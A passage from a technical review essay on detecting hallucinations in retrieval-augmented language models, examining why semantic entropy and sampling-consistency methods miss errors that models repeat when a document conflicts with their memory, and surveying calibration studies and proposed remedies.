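- the counterfactual part of FaithEval, whose passages contradict well-known facts
- the inconsistent part of FaithEval, whose passages contradict themselves

Semantic entropy was the best method on missing knowledge, but it and the other sampling methods did poorly on intrinsic errors. In one intrinsic case, Qwen2.5 7B on the inconsistent passages, Hajji and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.469 for semantic entropy, slightly worse than chance. Methods based on attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, scored between 0.682 and 0.722 on the same answers.

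This failure doesn't show in the overall results. With the study's eight datasets combined, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.746 and 0.797, depending on the model. Models tend to give varied wrong answers to questions about nonexistent things and uniform right answers to questions with a clear supporting passage. A detector can separate those two groups well and still be useless on questions where the supplied text and the model's memory disagree.

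A firm memory can explain the poor result on counterfactual passages. If the model has learned a fact well, it may repeat that fact in every sample, even though the passage contradicts it. On other questions, it may follow the passage in every sample. The entropy is 0 in both cases, so wrong and right answers get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

But Hajji and colleagues grade answers to these passages by faithfulness, so they would count "Alder" as a hallucination even when the announcement is forged. The result still matters for correctness, because the model could also answer "Alder" ten times when the announcement is genuine, and those answers would be wrong.

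Memory explains less about the inconsistent passages, where the right response is to recognise that the text gives no single answer. A model can pick the same version every time for other reasons, such as the order in which the two versions appear. Correct responses may also vary more than wrong ones, because there are more ways to say that a passage contradicts itself than to give a name. That could push the AUROC below 0.5.

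Soudani and colleagues provide better evidence about true documents. Their axioms failed most often on wrong answers that a document should have made more uncertain. However, their models' initial answers were mostly guesses, so the repeated errors in their data may not come from firm memories.

Memory can also mislead a detector when the document is merely incomplete. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) gave models only the top search result and used language models to judge whether it supported each answer. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD and 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA, both far below chance. In separate tests with two passages, the values were 0.757 and 0.754.

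Ansari and Agrahari found that models sometimes completed an answer from memory when the passage lacked the decisive fact. In other cases, the model declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. The figure for Qwen is imprecise because only seven of its 100 answers were supported. The labels also record only whether the passage supports an answer, so some "hallucinations" may have been true. Perplexity measures token probability rather than agreement among samples, but a memory strong enough to make an answer's tokens highly probable should usually make the samples agree as well.

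### Agreed errors in newer models

The studies by Zhou's and Hajji's groups used small models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. When models answered wrongly, all samples fell into one semantic cluster in 39% to 99% of cases, with the lowest share on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and the highest on financial summaries. An entropy threshold low enough to flag these errors would flag every other answer too.

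For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.481 on SQuAD and 0.492 on the financial summaries. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of by entailment, which can merge two summaries that differ only in a name or figure. This seems to have happened on the financial summaries. A measure that used the degrees of similarity without clustering the answers reached 0.750 there, so the samples differed in informative ways.

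On SQuAD, the same measure reached only 0.549, so better clustering would probably not have helped much there. Token probabilities helped identify some of the missed errors, but 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in a single cluster, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer.

None of these datasets was built around conflicts between a document and a model's memory, and models can repeat the same wrong answer even when they are given no document. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that when all of Qwen3 8B's samples for a TriviaQA question agreed, the answer was still wrong a quarter of the time. The results from newer models show that such errors are common, but not how many occur because a document was false or the model ignored it.

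### Missed errors compared with false alarms

Missed errors are better documented than false alarms. Zhou and colleagues observed models giving wrong answers in nearly every sample after reading a misleading passage, and Hajji and colleagues found semantic entropy no better than chance on one kind of contradictory text. False alarms remain unmeasured in the case most likely to cause them, when a true document contradicts a firm memory. Error rates at a threshold chosen beforehand are missing for both kinds of failure.

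The harm from false alarms and missed errors depends on who writes the documents and what happens to flagged answers. In a company database that trusted staff keep up to date, most documents that contradict the model are right. False alarms then do more harm than missed errors, because the detector would hold back the updates that the database exists to supply. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, which is why Pawar and colleagues report how many errors each method catches when it is allowed to flag at most 1% to 15% of correct answers.

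Missed errors matter more when outsiders can edit the documents or when a wrong answer can injure someone. For example, GPT-4o repeated an altered 45 mg dose of olanzapine. A pharmacist could dismiss a false alarm about a dose in minutes, but a wrong dose with a low score might go unchecked. An outdated memory does the most harm in services that report recent changes, such as product recalls, where the user gets the old answer with a low score even though the prompt contains the new one.

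Lowering the threshold, the usual response to missed errors, can be a very poor choice when a document contradicts the model's memory. Consider 1,000 questions with such a conflict, where 950 of the documents are genuine and 50 are forged. Suppose that each of ten samples gives the document's answer with probability 0.95, and that the user always sees that answer.

| The detector flags | False alarms | Errors caught | Errors missed |
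|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of 0.5 or more | 82 | 4 | 46 |
| Any disagreement | 381 | 20 | 30 |
| Every answer | 950 | 50 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to any disagreement catches 16 more errors and adds about 300 false alarms. That is about 19 false alarms for each additional error, the same ratio as flagging answers at random. If missing an error is worse than raising 19 false alarms, checking every answer is worthwhile. Otherwise, none of these flags is worth raising.

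The calculation assumes that the model follows forged documents as readily as genuine ones. Many false documents are less convincing, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested rejected a good share of them. If a model follows an implausible document in only some of its samples, the samples will disagree more often and the detector will do better than chance. The detector has no such advantage when the forgery is as convincing as the genuine announcement.

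## Whether agreement between samples measures confidence or correctness

In the last example, lowering the threshold worked no better than flagging answers at random, because the model followed forged and genuine documents equally often. The exact numbers don't matter. The result follows from four premises:

1. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy calculate their scores from a model's outputs for one prompt.
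2. The probability of each output depends only on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.
3. A forged announcement can have exactly the same wording as a genuine one.
4. Whether Brook is the chair depends on events at the organisation, not on the model.

If nine of ten samples name Brook, the semantic entropy is 0.33 and Brook's consistency score is 0.1. With the same prompt and samples, both scores are the same whether the announcement is genuine or forged, but the correct answer is different. Any entropy threshold is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, because a threshold above 0.33 passes Brook even if the announcement is forged, and a lower one flags Brook even if it is genuine.

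The first premise needs a small qualification, because the model that compares the samples also affects the scores and has learned facts of its own. But its task is to classify whether one text supports another, and what it learned in training about who chairs the organisation shouldn't change the result.

The third premise doesn't cover clumsy forgeries, which can make the samples disagree more. When the wording is the same in both versions, the argument also applies to other detectors, because token probabilities, a model's stated confidence and its internal states all depend on the same model and prompt and so don't differ between the versions. A person who saw only the prompt couldn't tell the versions apart either.

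Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, derive a more general version from Bayes' rule. Among questions on which the context and the model's memory disagree, and for any score,

P(context right | score) / P(memory right | score) = [P(context right) / P(memory right)] × [P(score | context right) / P(score | memory right)]

If the score is equally likely whichever source is right, the last fraction is 1 and seeing the score doesn't change the odds. With 950 genuine announcements and 50 equally convincing forgeries, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the context, whatever the semantic entropy.

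Pham Van and Tran tested a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's next-token probabilities with and without a document. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with true and with false facts in the prompt. The divergence was 0.069 higher on average with the false facts, so it gave some warning about the context. But when the facts were false, it averaged 0.375 if the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 if it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A large divergence suggested a conflict but didn't show whether the model's memory was right. They did not test semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT.

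### Calibration as the link to correctness

A defender of the detectors can accept this argument and reply that the detectors can be useful across many questions without being right about every answer. Confidence differs from correctness but can still predict it, because a model's sampled answers tend to agree more when they are right. This is why semantic entropy works fairly well on questions without documents.

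Agreement between samples indicates correctness to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Calibration is defined over a particular set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on something else.

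A detector can rank answers well without this, but a threshold chosen on one set of questions gives similar error rates on another only if agreement relates to accuracy in a similar way on both.

Calibration of this kind can arise from ordinary training. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, slightly lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions would reduce its training loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should make this easy improvement if the model's internal state already reflects, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. They prove parts of this explanation and describe the whole as a conjecture.

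Their experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit the prediction. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction tuning raises accuracy by 3.7% on average, while increasing calibration error by 13.1%. Adding the chat format that most products use increased the error by another 2.74%. So the link between confidence and correctness is weakest in the models most people use, even when the evidence doesn't conflict with the model's memory.

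### Why a conflict can break the link

Conflicts between a document and the model's memory add a different problem, because how often the document is right depends on its source. Suppose a model gives the document's answer in 95% of its samples whenever the two conflict. If the documents come from a company database where 95% of the conflicting ones are true, the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. On a public forum where only 40% are true, it would be just as confident but right 40% of the time. If nothing in the prompt identifies the source, the same model cannot be calibrated for both.

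Pham Van and Tran express the same point as a decision problem. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and withholding the answer earns 0. If a share π of the conflicting documents is right, a detector that always passes the document's answer earns an average of

π × 1 + (1 − π) × (−1) = 2π − 1

That is 0.90 for the database and −0.20 for the forum, so passing is better than withholding for the database but worse for the forum. The average for any fixed rule is a straight line in π, and no fixed rule is best at every value of π. The researchers write of the prior odds, "which no single input reveals". Drawing more samples from the same input doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the model's confidence more precise.

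The explanation for why models become calibrated also gives little reason to expect calibration here. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their argument has to hold for each set of test questions separately, which is plausible if similar questions made up a reasonable part of the training data. Training data cannot reflect how reliable a particular company's database will be next year, though they might reflect how often people repeat an announcement's claims.

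Experiments show that documents change calibration. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. They measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). For an answer with a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

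| Passages in the prompt | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Five supporting, five irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |

With a supporting passage, agreement became a much better guide to correctness. Some of that improvement comes from the models being right more often, since high confidence is barely penalized when the answer is right. With only irrelevant passages, the models became strongly overconfident and made more mistakes on questions they had answered reliably without any passages. An agreement threshold chosen on questions without passages would therefore correspond to a different likelihood of being correct in each row.

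None of these rows includes passages that contradict the models' memory, and little research covers that case. *NOVA* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to state their confidence more accurately, observes that most work on knowledge conflicts tries to select the right side rather than calibrate confidence. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) similarly criticizes retrieval research in general for focusing mostly on answer quality when the retrieved passages are useful.

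### Common misconceptions

Confidence can also be a poor guide to correctness when no document is supplied, on questions where people often believe the wrong answer. A model that learned a popular falsehood in training will tend to repeat it across samples. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 such questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values for semantic entropy on it of 0.56 for GPT-2, 0.60 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.55 for Mistral 7B and 0.58 for Qwen2 7B.

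The same study trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is right. On the same four models, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The models therefore seem to contain information about correctness that doesn't show in how much their answers vary.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of probes. The researchers had the models read prewritten right and wrong answers, but a detector in use has to judge answers the model writes itself. Semantic entropy also has only one value per question, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which is what the probes learned to do. On three more ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as the internal methods. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone were close to chance on other datasets, with average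 AUROC values from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised these averages considerably for the larger models.

Even a very good probe might misjudge the answer "Brook", because Brook's appointment came after the model was trained. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA, by contrast, were already false when the models were trained, and the training data included correct information about many of them. A probe that detects agreement with what the model has learned could rate "Brook" as false in both versions of the example, which would be a false alarm whenever the announcement is genuine.

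### The narrower claim about unstable errors

Another reply is that Farquhar and colleagues never promised that semantic entropy would catch these errors. They aim only to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change when someone asks again. In their blog post, they write that a low score lets users be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error, and they warn against relying on the method too much.

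This is a fair defence against the charge of missed errors. If a method is designed to find errors that vary between samples, then accepting ten identical answers taken from a forged announcement is not a failure by that standard.

Semantic entropy can still flag correct answers. Suppose the announcement is genuine, and six samples answer Brook while four answer Alder. The Alder answers are confabulations as the semantic entropy paper defines them, because they are wrong and depend on the random seed. The Brook answers are correct, but semantic entropy flags them too because it gives the whole prompt one score.

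The reply also does little to help someone decide which answers to trust. The same blog post lists identifying "which questions an LLM is likely to get wrong" as one use of the method. A developer who shows users every answer with a low score is treating stability as evidence of correctness. The risk depends on how many of the model's errors are stable.

### Errors repeated across samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated self-consistent errors from other wrong answers. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished each kind of error from correct answers on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), with no documents in the prompt.

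| Model | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.461 | 0.882 | 0.522 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.478 | 0.825 | 0.445 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.543 | 0.876 | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.363 | 0.821 | 0.449 | 0.909 |

The low values for repeated errors follow almost directly from the definition. If all the samples agree, the discrete entropy is 0, so correct answers can only match that score or exceed it. An AUROC below 0.5 means that some correct answers varied. The high values for varying errors support the narrower claim, since semantic entropy does very well on the errors it is meant to find.

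The frequency of repeated errors is more informative because it doesn't follow from a definition. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors was therefore the kind that agreement cannot reveal. These results don't show whether the trend continues in today's much more capable models, but Pawar and colleagues found errors in GPT-5.4 that its samples agreed on, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

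Errors that a model repeats across samples are often specific to that model. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model is therefore useful for catching mistakes learned in training. It is less useful for catching errors caused by a forged document, because two models that read the same forgery can make the same mistake.

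*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement and correctness as separate dimensions when preparing data to train a model. The researchers draw six answers per question and sort the questions into four groups by whether any answer is right and whether the semantic entropy is 0. In one group, the entropy is 0 and no answer is right. The researchers can calculate the entropy from the answers alone, but they need a reference answer to tell this group from the one where the model is both consistent and right.

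### The blindness test

*Reliability Scales Inversely*, the study that found lower semantic entropy on later false claims in a long answer than on the first, offers a mathematical reason why such errors escape detection. Chakrabarti compares the probability that a model gives each possible next token, p_M, with the probability from a stronger model called the oracle, p_O. The disagreement about a token x is

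δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

The average of δ² over the model's own choices equals the square of the average disagreement δ plus the variance of δ. Chakrabarti calls this variance "risk". It depends on the oracle's probabilities, so nobody can calculate it from the model's outputs alone.

Suppose a model gives Brook and Alder a probability of 0.5 each, so its entropy is 0.69. If the oracle also gives each name 0.5, the variance is 0. If the oracle gives Brook 0.99 and Alder 0.01, the variance is about 5.3. The model's probabilities and entropy are the same in both cases because, as with the two versions of the announcement, only something outside the model has changed.

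In the experiments, the entropy of the next token rose at the start of a false claim and halved within one token, while the disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve. For Qwen3 8B, semantic entropy averaged 0.255 on the first false claim in a run and 0.167 on later ones.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Chakrabarti's claim that detectors of this kind can't detect the risk. A score can predict a quantity that isn't used to calculate it, as semantic entropy does when it predicts errors on trivia questions without access to the answers. The test also compared false claims only with other false claims. If true claims had even lower entropy, the detector could still rank true and false claims correctly, although a fixed threshold would miss more of the later errors. The oracle is another language model, so a large disagreement with it doesn't prove that a claim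 is false.

### Firm answers that change with the prompt

Agreement among answers to a bare question also doesn't reliably predict how a model will answer once the prompt contains evidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 samples. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly would do so 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so most of these memories must have been firm. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% when the researchers added answers supposedly from other AI systems, all naming the same plausible but wrong answer.

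In one example, the model had named Marcelo Viana every time as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. After seeing the other systems agree on Jacob Palis, it changed its answer to Palis.

The model's answers to the questions alone had a semantic entropy of 0, but confidence depends on the prompt, so that score no longer applied once the prompt contained the wrong answers.

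Two very different spreads of answers could produce the 33.8% figure. The model might have given the right answer in about a third of the samples for every question and the same wrong answer in the rest. The entropy would then be about 0.64 for every question, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all. Alternatively, the model might have answered about a third of the questions correctly in every sample and given the same wrong answer in every sample for the others. The entropy would then be 0 for every question, and the detector would miss every error.

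How far accuracy falls also depends heavily on the test. A later experiment in the same study used the same model and again used unanimous wrong answers from other systems. Accuracy fell to 62% in one group of questions and 81% in another. These figures exclude refusals and come from a different set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 33.8%.

The two groups differed in what Xu and colleagues call neighbour consistency, which measures whether a model also knows facts related to the answer. The researchers ask about eight related questions per fact and draw ten answers to each. If p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to p_m are the shares for the m related questions, the score is

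p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

A model scores 0.56 if it always answers the main question correctly but gets four related questions right in 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of samples. It scores 0 if it gets any related question wrong in every sample.

When asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway began, one model always gave the right answer, Belfast. But it also answered that Belfast is not in Waldo County. When given a passage mentioning that Burnham Junction is in that county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction. Sampling only the main question would not have revealed the model's error about Belfast's location.

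In tests on four models, the researchers compared the 35% of facts that scored highest with the 35% that scored lowest. The models had already answered nearly all of them correctly every time. When other systems supplied misleading answers or facts, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points in the high-scoring group and by 23 to 29 points in the low-scoring group. The high-scoring group also contained better-known and easier facts, which may explain part of the difference.

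This score cannot replace a detector, because calculating it requires the correct answers to all the questions. The study also tested only facts that don't change over time, and its misleading material always pointed to a wrong answer, so keeping the original answer was always right. A model that knows a great deal about Alder's time as chair might have high neighbour consistency and be more likely to keep answering "Alder", even when the announcement that Brook has taken over is genuine.

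## Checks that add evidence about which source is right

A check can distinguish a correct answer of "Brook" from a wrong one only if it uses information that differs between the genuine announcement and the forged one, such as the source's past record or an independent document. Many proposed remedies add no such information, although some improve detection considerably on ordinary questions.

### Whether the document supports the answer

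Soudani and colleagues used their axioms to design a correction for existing uncertainty scores. The model answers the question q without the document (r₁) and with it (r₂). The correction is then

α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(c, q, r₁) + k₃ × R(c, q, r₂)

corrected score = (k₄ − α) × U

Here U is the original score with the document c in the prompt, E measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and R measures how well the document supports an answer. E and R range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the four constants using 300 validation questions per dataset. Their best version measures support with MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, and sets the constants to 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

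If the announcement makes the model switch from Alder to Brook, α is 0.90 and the correction multiplies the score by 0.30. If the model keeps answering Alder, α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.15.

| Samples (Brook / Alder) | Answer shown | Entropy | Corrected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 | Brook | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 6 / 4 | Alder | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0 / 10 | Alder | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the correction removes the false alarm on Brook and still flags Alder in the 6/4 split. Both decisions are right if the announcement is genuine and wrong if it is forged. When all ten samples give the outdated answer, the correction has no effect, because the score is 0 and multiplying it by 1.15 leaves it at 0. The older estimator that Soudani and colleagues used is less likely to give exactly 0, but raising a low score by 15% will seldom push it over a threshold.

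On ordinary questions, the correction helps substantially. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama2-chat with documents retrieved by Contriever.

| Version | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
| Corrected, support measured by an entailment model | 0.698 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| Corrected, support measured by MiniCheck | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.725 |

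A third version measured how much the document changed the model's token probabilities, without checking what the document meant. This version slightly lowered the AUROC on all three datasets.

Even the MiniCheck version helped little with wrong answers that the model repeated after reading the document. Entropy should rise for these answers. The share for which it did went from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA but stayed at about a third on the other two datasets. The gains seem to come more from lower scores on right answers that the document supports. They also depend on the axioms' assumption that the document is true.

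### Separate estimates for faithful and unfaithful answers

Fadeeva and colleagues do not assume that a supported answer is correct. Their method, FRANQ, splits the probability that a claim is true into two parts:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

AlignScore, a model trained to compare claims with evidence, estimates whether the documents support the claim. FRANQ then uses one uncertainty measure if the claim is faithful to the documents and another if it isn't. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy if the answer is faithful and EigV, the count-like measure of distinct meanings, if it isn't. For claims in longer texts, it uses the probability the language model gave the claim's words. If the claim is unfaithful, FRANQ calculates this probability without the documents in the prompt, which requires another pass through the language model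 but no new answers.

These measures have different scales, so Fadeeva and colleagues convert each one to a probability using examples labelled true or false. Their main version does this separately for faithful and unfaithful claims. They report that FRANQ detects factual errors more accurately than existing methods across several datasets and models.

Suppose that Brook has a 0.95 probability of being faithful, that 90% of faithful answers with similar entropy were true in the training examples, and that the figure for unfaithful ones was 10%. FRANQ then gives Brook a probability of

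0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The result is the same for the forged announcement. The 90% comes from examples with Wikipedia passages, so it also depends on how reliable those passages are. On a forum where only 40% of such answers are true, the probability should be below 0.4. The researchers chose the measure for faithful answers mainly to catch misreadings, such as picking the wrong name from a passage that mentions several people, and it cannot check the passage itself.

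In a longer text, FRANQ would class "Alder" as unfaithful to the announcement and rate it by its probability without the announcement. A firm memory makes that probability high, so FRANQ could rate the outdated answer as likely to be true even when the announcement is genuine.

### Signs of memory inside the model

Another approach checks a model's internal state for signs that an answer came from the prompt or from training. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) extends an earlier method, ReDeEP, which separately scores some attention heads that copy material from the prompt and the feed-forward layers that store much of what the model learned in training. Wang measures both with semantic entropy probes, which estimate from the model's internal state whether its sampled answers would vary. Once the probes are trained, the method needs no repeated samples.

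The context score compares the probe's output for the current token with its outputs for the context tokens that receive the most attention. The memory score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the probe's output. In the final weighted sum, an answer is more suspect if its memory score is higher or its context score is lower.

Wang tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on HalluRAG, a dataset of errors in retrieval systems. The AUROC of Wang's method ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.69 to 0.76 for ReDeEP. On RAGTruth with Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.70 for the memory score alone, 0.76 for the context score alone and 0.78 for the two together, the same as ReDeEP.

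Wang defines hallucinations in retrieval systems as statements that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support, so this method detects unfaithful answers. In the running example, a detector that rates an answer as less likely to be a hallucination when it uses the context would tend to pass Brook and flag Alder in both versions.

### Passages that led to right answers

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, train a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular language model. To create the training data, they have the language model answer each question from one passage at a time and score the passage as

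usefulness = (a + e) / 2

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e is how well the passage supports the answer, from 0 to 1. A genuine announcement that leads the model to answer Brook scores 1. A forged one scores 0.5, because the answer is well supported but wrong. Unlike a check of support alone, this training penalises false passages.

In use, the predictor receives only the question and each passage. The highest predicted usefulness among the five retrieved passages determines the answer's uncertainty. This method's AUROC matched or exceeded that of semantic entropy in all 18 combinations of three models and six datasets. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.84 on PopQA, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy, and 0.81 compared with 0.59 on questions about things that don't exist.

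Part of this success comes from information about correctness. When the researchers trained the predictor to rank passages only by how well they supported the answers, the average AUROC on development data fell by 0.08 for each of the three models.

Such a predictor might learn that certain passages tend to mislead, for example because they are vague or badly written. It can't distinguish between two announcements with the same wording, and it has no information about who published them. Using the highest score is also risky when one of the five passages is a convincing forgery, because that passage alone can make the answer look safe.

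### How reliable the source has been

The company database and the public forum from the earlier comparison differ in how often their documents are right. Pham Van and Tran propose giving the system each source's accuracy rate as an explicit prior, which the user can change.

Suppose the model's memory is right on 70% of questions like the one about the chair. Suppose also that the memory and the announcement's source make errors independently, and that exactly one of them is right in this case. The odds then come from comparing the probability that only the source is right with the probability that only the memory is right.

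| Source is right | Announcement right, memory wrong | Memory right, announcement wrong | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | About 8 to 1 for Brook |
| 60% of the time | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 | About 1.6 to 1 for Alder |

The two rows can have identical samples, and therefore identical scores from both detectors. Under these assumptions, Brook is the better answer whenever the source is more reliable than the model's memory.

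The odds of 8 to 1 are lower than the 19 to 1 in the earlier example with 950 genuine announcements and 50 forgeries, because that example counted only documents that contradicted the model. Here, the 95% applies to all documents from the source, and the contradiction is evidence against the announcement because the model's memory is usually right. A developer who measures reliability only on past conflicts should not adjust for the memory's overall accuracy again.

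In practice, both answers can be wrong, as in the olanzapine example. If two wrong answers never match, the probabilities with the 60% source are 48% for Alder, 31% for Brook and 21% for someone else. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, withholding the answer is best, because neither name's probability exceeds 50%.

The 70% also needs checking against real answers. A model's memory of who chairs an organisation becomes less reliable with time, unlike its memory of a birthplace. Even consistent answers with high neighbour consistency can't show whether a fact has changed since training.

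Further documents can help if their errors are independent. Suppose Alder and Brook are the only candidates, and a second source that is right 90% of the time also names Brook. This multiplies the odds in favour of Brook by nine, so the 1.6 to 1 for Alder becomes about 5.8 to 1 for Brook. A copy of the original announcement would not change the odds.

Pham Van and Tran built a system that uses such a prior. The model first writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, once without random sampling and five times with it. The number of times a note appears is one of the inputs that a small trained model uses to estimate whether it is true. Agreement between samples is thus evidence about the model's memory, separate from the question of whether to trust the document. The language model then states what the context says and what it knows itself, and a classifier estimates the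 probability P that each candidate answer is right. For answers from the context, the system adjusts this estimate:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Here π is the share of contexts the user expects to be right, and π₀ is the share that were right in the classifier's training data, which was 0.25. If the classifier gives Brook a probability of 0.5, the adjusted probability is 0.98 for a source that is right 95% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 10% of the time.

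The researchers tested the system on GRACE, which pairs each question with four versions of the context: correct, incomplete, wrong, and containing both the right and a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and withheld answers count as neither. The system scored 45.3 with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, while the best competing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. Without the notes, the system's scores fell by 21.7 and 14.4 points. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the system on GRACE.

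The method did less well on ClashEval, the dataset from Wu, Wu and Zou, in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts. With Llama, it scored −29.1, meaning wrong answers outnumbered right ones. This was better than most competing methods, but a method that ignored the document scored −9.5, partly because it withheld 62% of its answers. The prior was 0.25 although only about 11% of the documents were right, and the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. An accurate prior therefore isn't enough if the probability it adjusts is badly wrong.

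Someone also has to find out how reliable each source is, for example by checking a sample of past conflicts against trusted records. Even an accurate average reliability figure offers little protection if an attacker adds one forged announcement to an otherwise reliable database, because the system would accept the forgery based on the other documents' record. Preventing this requires checking the announcement itself, for example by confirming it with the organisation named as its issuer.

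### Answers from other models

Asking a second model can expose errors that the first model repeats in every sample. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) average the cluster shares of several models and then calculate semantic entropy from those averages, in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. The result equals the average entropy within each model plus a measure of how much the models disagree with each other. If one model always answers Brook and another always answers Alder, each has an entropy of 0, but the averaged share of each answer is 50%, so the ensemble's entropy is 0.69.

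Wei and colleagues applied the method to computer programs, grouping those that produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Among easy problems for which at least three of six sampled programs were wrong, five or six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of problems for GLM4 9B and 49% for Qwen3 8B. With three programs from each model, the figure dropped to 6%. They also report that the ensemble improved the accuracy of deciding which programs to accept by 53.4% when the rate of accepting wrong programs had to stay low.

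This evidence concerns programming errors. An ensemble helps less against a forged announcement, because both models may follow it. If the second model answers without seeing the announcement, it will probably say Alder in both versions of the example. That answer only confirms what was already known, that the announcement contradicts what models learned.

A second model's answer is weaker evidence when both models were trained on the same data. If two models' memories were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9% of questions. But if both learned a fact from the same web pages and it has since changed, both will be wrong. In the extreme case where all their errors have this cause, both are wrong on 30% of questions, and the second model's matching answer adds no evidence. Tan and colleagues found that a second model seldom shared the first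 one's repeated errors on science and trivia questions, but errors from outdated facts should be shared much more often, since every model trained before the change would have learned the old fact.

A model trained after Brook's appointment could provide new evidence. If it names Brook without seeing the announcement, it must have learned this from other text. Its answer then supports Brook's appointment, as long as that text doesn't repeat the forgery.

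### Thresholds with a limit on false alarms

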